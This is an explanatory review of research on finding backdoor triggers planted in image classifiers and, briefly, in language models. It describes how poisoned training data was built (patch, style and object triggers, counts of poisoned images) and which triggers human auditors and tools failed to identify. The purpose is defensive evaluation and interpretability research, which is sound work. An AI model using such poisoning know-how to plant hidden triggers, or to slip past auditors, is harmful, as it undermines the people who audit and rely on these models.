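| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladle | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Object | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Object | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Object | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
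| Donut | Object | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The patches covered about 8% of the photo. The researchers varied their colours, added noise and blurred their edges so that the network could not just learn to react to a sharp edge. For the style triggers they used style transfer, which redraws a photo in the colours and textures of another picture. For the object triggers they relabelled photos that already contained the object, much as Wenger and colleagues did with jeans. They used about 430 poisoned images for each patch or style and about 850 for each object. The object triggers still worked much less often, perhaps because a real fork may be small, half hidden or seen from an odd angle.

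Four of the triggers are source-specific. For each attack image with one of these triggers, the researchers added one cover image. They do not report how often these triggers worked on images from other classes, so the triggers may not have been limited to their source classes.

### Heat maps of triggered images

Someone who already has a triggered image could use a saliency method, which draws a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the label. The researchers tested 16 of these methods. Ten calculate how small changes to the pixels would alter the score, and the other six hide or change parts of the image and record the effect.

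The test used 100 photos with patch triggers and measured the correlation between each heat map and the trigger's true outline. The baseline was a simple edge detector, which highlights outlines in the photo without using the network. Ten of the 16 methods did no better on average than the edge detector, and five did only modestly better. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records how the score changes, beat it consistently, on both the ResNet50 and a VGG19 with the same patches.

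The measure is somewhat harsh because it can penalize accurate maps. If the network relied on the emoji's eyes, a map that highlighted only the eyes would be accurate but would correlate weakly with the whole patch. For a source-specific trigger, an accurate map should also highlight some of the source object, because the attack works only when both the green star and the wallet are present. But these methods also had a large advantage, because they were given images containing the trigger, which most defenders don't have.

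### Tools that draw the trigger

The researchers then tested nine tools that create or retrieve pictures of possible triggers without seeing a triggered image. SNAFUE and the adversarial patches of Brown and colleagues were two of them. The others were:

- TABOR, an extension of Neural Cleanse that adds further penalties on the size and strength of the reconstructed pattern. Its developers had recovered triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger ones. The researchers reproduced the results on small triggers before adapting TABOR to ImageNet, and let its pattern cover the whole image when looking for styles.
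- Four versions of feature visualisation. Two optimise a picture to activate the target class's output, and two optimise pictures to activate inner neurons that raise that output. One version of each kind builds the picture from waves (a Fourier parameterisation), and the other draws it with a small network called a CPPN.
- Two kinds of feature-level adversary. One adjusts the latents of an image generator for each patch, as in the 2021 work. The other, RFLA-Gen, retrains the generator itself, which can then produce any number of different patches.

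For each trigger, the researchers made 100 pictures with each of nine tools and kept the ten with the best loss. A separate group of 100 people judged each tool's pictures, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine tools. Participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The options were images for patches and styles and words for objects, and the wrong ones resembled the right one in colour or meaning.

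The table groups the results by type of trigger. The object column averages four triggers and each of the other groups averages two.

| Tool | Patches, universal | Patches, source-specific | Styles, universal | Styles, source-specific | Objects, universal | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 14% | 26% | 30% | 24% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 14% | 8% | 22% | 14% | 7% | 12% |
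| Fourier, target class | 16% | 8% | 19% | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 48% | 11% | 11% | 9% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, target class | 86% | 37% | 11% | 1% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 40% | 56% | 13% | 24% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversaries | 78% | 24% | 9% | 16% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 41% | 43% | 24% | 2% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 51% | 7% | 10% | 11% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 72% | 45% | 8% | 7% | 81% | 49% |

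TABOR and the two Fourier tools gave people almost no help. SNAFUE and the two kinds of feature-level adversary were the best single tools, but people using them were still wrong more than half of the time.

Success rates varied widely across triggers, even for the same tool. From the ordinary feature-level adversaries, 98% of people identified the fork but only 10% identified the strawberry. From RFLA-Gen's pictures, 1% identified the fork and 69% the strawberry. With the best tool for each trigger, people would have been right 72% of the time, but an auditor who does not know the trigger can't choose tools that way. Looking at the output of all nine tools raised the average only from 47% to 49%, a difference well within sampling error.

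SNAFUE returned the right patch among its ten choices in only two of the four cases, even when its pool of photos included the four patch triggers.

No tool helped a majority of people identify any of the style triggers, even though the triggers worked on 82% to 100% of images. Four of the nine tools make or retrieve small patches, which poorly show a change to the whole image. The other five can show changes across the whole image but did hardly any better. In TrojAI, detectors found whole-image filters more easily than polygons, so a trigger may be hard for people to identify even when detectors find it easily.

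The researchers also tried using CLIP instead of people to match the pictures to the eight options. Its average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6% to 21%, depending on the tool, and was lowest for feature-level adversaries, SNAFUE, and RFLA-Gen, the three tools that helped people most. A developer who had relied on CLIP to compare the tools would therefore have rejected those three. This version of CLIP dates from 2021, and a current vision-language model might do much better.

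### Universal and source-specific triggers

Across the nine individual tools, people identified the universal triggers 35% of the time and the source-specific ones 18% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because every object trigger was universal and the objects were relatively easy to identify. For patches alone, the figures were 43% and 24%. For styles, they were 16% and 12%, both close to chance.

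Four source-specific triggers, two of them styles that hardly anyone could identify, are too few to show that tying a trigger to a class makes it harder to name. Both universal patches had higher averages than both source-specific ones, but this would happen by chance one time in six if the source class made no difference. A clownfish may also be easier to recognise than a strawberry, and the wrong options may have been harder for some triggers than for others. With three of the tools (adversarial patches, TABOR and, by a small margin, RFLA-Gen), people did better on the source-specific patches than on the universal ones.

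The test also made source-specific triggers easier to find than they would be in practice. The researchers ran every tool on photos of the correct source class, except for the feature visualisations, which use no source images. A defender who knew only that the target was "orangutan" would have 999 possible source classes to try.

A tool may not always need photos of the source class to help people identify a trigger. From CPPN pictures for the target class, "orangutan", 73% of people identified the green star, although the tool had used no photos of wallets, the source class. The star alone probably raised the network's score for "orangutan", even if it changed the label mainly on wallets. However, only 1% of people identified the strawberry from the same kind of picture.

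### Choosing from eight answers

Multiple choice makes the answers easy to mark, but people may choose the right answer without recognising the trigger. TABOR's pictures look essentially like random noise, yet 45% of people correctly chose the jellybeans and 47% the strawberry. The researchers suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than the others, which a difference in colour could be enough to cause.

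Very low scores are also informative. If 100 people guessed at random, about 12 or 13 would be right, and a score of 0 or 1 would be extremely unlikely. Nobody identified the jellybeans from SNAFUE's photos, so the photos must have misled people.

A useful control would be to run each tool on the original, unpoisoned network and ask people the same questions. If they still chose the jellybeans 45% of the time, that result would not show that the tool had helped them. Asking people to describe the trigger without giving them options would also be informative, because an auditor would not normally have a list that was certain to contain the answer.

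### The 2024 competition

A competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, used the same network. In the main contest, entrants had to produce ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 triggers and beat the earlier best of 49%, which *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* attributes to all nine tools combined. In a second challenge, entrants had one guess to name each of four secret object triggers, using any method. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe the entries and results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives the ranking.

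| Method | What it produces | Place in the main contest | Secret triggers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Pictures | First, with a new record | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Pictures and text | Second | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Words | Third | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Pictures | Fourth | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Photos | Not entered | 1 of 4 |

Prototype Generation, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, optimises pixels to activate the target class's output. It puts few constraints on how the pictures look and rewards variety among them, in the hope that at least one will contain the trigger. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the class score produced the class's strongest ordinary features and hid subtler ones such as triggers. They changed the objective to cosine similarity, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

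RFLA-Gen2, by Jieun Yun and colleagues, retrains an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong label without resembling the target class. A backdoor can also make a network confuse the target class with classes that look like the trigger, even if the trigger looks nothing like the target. The team compared the compromised network with a clean one to find such changes, and used them to help choose the most informative patches from several training runs.

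FEUD, by Hayden Moore, David Shriver and colleagues, first optimises a patch, penalising similarity to five example pictures of the target class so that the patch does not just become a picture of the target. A program based on CLIP then describes the patch in words, and a diffusion model, which generates realistic images, redraws the patch to fit the description.

FEUD's text descriptions can help turn a vague pattern into a recognisable object, but sometimes it is the wrong object. The text for the clownfish patch correctly mentioned a clownfish, and 92% of people identified it. For the jaguar style, the text described a dog standing in grass. The target class was "vizsla", a breed of dog, so FEUD had probably recovered features of the target instead of the trigger. For the apple, the text mentioned a blue and green object in someone's hands, and only 3% of people chose the apple.

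FEUD's recognition rates in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* average 45%, so it took second place without beating the old record. People identified the two universal patches 82% and 92% of the time and the source-specific ones 45% and 17%. Universal patches were also identified more often in the earlier results, but the new results add little evidence about source-specific triggers because the triggers and the network were the same.

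### Testing words instead of drawing pictures

TextCAVs does not draw anything. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, start with a list of words and calculate how strongly each one pushes the classifier towards a class. CLIP turns the word c into a vector T(c), and a linear layer h converts this into the classifier's own representation. The sensitivity of class t to the word is then

S(c, t) = w_t · h(T(c))

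where w_t holds the weights that the classifier's last layer uses to compute the score for class t. Once h exists, testing another word takes almost no computing and no images.

To train h, Nicolson and colleagues pass ordinary photos through both CLIP and the classifier, and adjust h to turn CLIP's vector for each photo into the classifier's. The classifier cannot process text, so there is no correct answer to compare with when h converts a word. They therefore train a second layer, g, that converts in the opposite direction, and penalise

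‖g(h(T(c))) − T(c)‖

which is small if a word's vector returns nearly unchanged after a round trip.

A list of the words with the highest sensitivity would mostly describe the target class itself. For the competition, Nicolson instead ranked words by the difference in sensitivity between the compromised network and a clean one. For example, spoons were the secret trigger for "lawn mower". Suppose the sensitivity of "lawn mower" to "grass" is 2.0 in the compromised network and 1.9 in the clean one, and its sensitivity to "spoon" is 0.9 in the compromised network and 0.1 in the clean one. "Spoon" ranks first because its difference is 0.8, compared with 0.1 for "grass".

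Both methods that identified all four secret triggers used a clean network for comparison. This probably gave them a considerable advantage, since the organisers had made the compromised network by briefly retraining a standard ResNet50, and clean versions of that network are easy to get. A defender with an unusual model trained by someone else may have no comparable clean network.

SNAFUE's wrong guesses also suggest why the comparison helps. The secret trigger for "drum" was a carrot, but SNAFUE's user guessed a barrel. The trigger for "punching bag" was a potted plant, but the user guessed boxing gloves. Barrels look like drums, and boxing gloves appear beside punching bags, so SNAFUE may well have found associations that the network had before anyone tampered with it.

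TextCAVs can also expose an association that comes from biased data. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays after removing every patient with a collapsed lung but no visible medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They then tested 5,000 sentences from medical reports. Of the 50 sentences most strongly linked to "collapsed lung", 44 referred to devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the original data.

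It is less clear how well the method would work on source-specific triggers. Each word has one sensitivity per target class, regardless of the source image. The method would reveal the strawberry if strawberries alone raised the score for "goose". If the network responds only to a strawberry combined with a red wolf, the word "strawberry" might not stand out. The secret triggers were all universal, so they could not test this.

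### Planted triggers and ordinary mistakes

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* warns that planted links tend to be unusually strong, so they may be much easier to find than a network's ordinary mistakes. The planted patches worked on at least 92% of images, whereas few of SNAFUE's natural patches worked on even half.

However, a stronger link did not always make a trigger easier to name. Style triggers had an average attack success rate of 94% but were the hardest to identify, while object triggers averaged 37% and were often easy. How easily people can identify a trigger probably depends more on whether the tool can draw it and whether they have a word for it.

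Planted triggers are also conspicuous because they are arbitrary. A fork has nothing to do with cicadas, so anyone who sees forks in the pictures for "cicada" will suspect them. An ordinary mistake may involve something that seems to belong, such as a barrel in the pictures for "drum". *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes the benchmark as "a basic sanity check", which seems right, since a tool that can't find a planted fork is unlikely to find a subtler association, though finding the fork doesn't guarantee that it will.

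### Accessories in face recognition

In face recognition, the likely triggers are things people wear, which makes it practical to search a list of them. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, first look for any pattern v that makes the network identify people as the target person t, by minimising

E[ CE(f(x + v), t) + λ1·TV(v) + λ2·|v| ]

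where f is the network and the average covers clean photos x. The pattern need not look like a real object. The program then takes pictures of 50 sunglasses, hats, bow ties, moustaches and masks, and finds the position and size at which each one best matches the pattern. It pastes each object onto clean photos in that position and ranks the objects by how often they fool the network.

Raj and colleagues tested this on 50 networks, each with a different accessory as its universal trigger. The search list contained similar accessories but not the exact ones the attacker had used. An accessory of the right type and colour was among the top five for 74% of the networks, compared with 56% for a simpler search that tried each object in many positions and sizes. When they added 101 unrelated objects to the list, the figures fell to 68% and 38%.

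Many of the wrong answers still worked as triggers. For 92% of the networks, the program found an accessory that fooled the network on more than 80% of photos. That is enough to prove the network unsafe, but someone searching the training data for red hats would miss the poisoned photos if the real trigger was a blue hat.

Ten further networks required two accessories together, such as a red hat and a blue bow tie. The program divides the pattern into regions and looks for the best object in each, leaving the rest of the pattern in place because the hat alone would have no effect. A source-specific trigger poses a similar problem, since it has no effect unless the image belongs to the source class. The program included the correct pair in its top five for only 20% of the ten networks, although the pairs it found fooled them on 89% of photos on average.

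The method is much less reliable for deciding whether a network has a backdoor. In a test on ten clean and ten compromised networks, it flagged half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues attribute this to unintended triggers, which is plausible because Tao and colleagues found many natural triggers in clean models. Raj and colleagues also report that the method caught 94% of the compromised networks, but with only ten networks, that figure must be an average over several runs.

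### Newer generators and sparse features

Later work has used better image generators to search for readable triggers. *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion* (Mirzaei, 2025) uses the suspect classifier to guide a diffusion model, which generates candidate triggers without any training data. The method aims to avoid a common weakness of trigger inversion, which is that the reconstructed pattern may be an adversarial perturbation rather than the planted trigger. However, a generated image can look realistic without showing the trigger, as FEUD's dog in the grass did.

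Other researchers look inside the network using sparse autoencoders, which break its activations into a long list of features, most of them inactive for any one input. In the notation of *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), a paper on language models, the features for an activation vector r are

z = σ(W_enc·(r − b))

and a second step reconstructs the vector as W_dec·z + b. Training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to make the reconstruction accurate, while σ keeps most entries of z at zero. If the trigger has an entry of its own, a person may be able to name it by looking at the inputs that activate it.

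The results so far are mixed and come mainly from language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to another language after certain trigger words. It found features that respond to the triggers, but changing some of them gave no useful control over the switch. Changing features at a bottleneck inside the network gave the most control.

The TrojAI researchers had less success with a language model whose trigger was the word "playfully". They compared the autoencoder features active on triggered and ordinary text, in a compromised model and a clean one. In several layers, the two sets of features overlapped less in the compromised model than in the clean one, as expected if the compromised model had a special feature for the trigger. But the overlap between different kinds of harmless text was also lower, so they could not conclude that the autoencoder had found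 the trigger.

For images, the nearest equivalent is the work of Chen, Li and Peng, who found natural associations in vision transformers, such as graffiti with "freight car". The green star would be a harder test of the method, because a feature that responds to stars would also be active on the cover images, which the network labels correctly. To explain the backdoor, the method would have to find the star and show that it matters only on a wallet.
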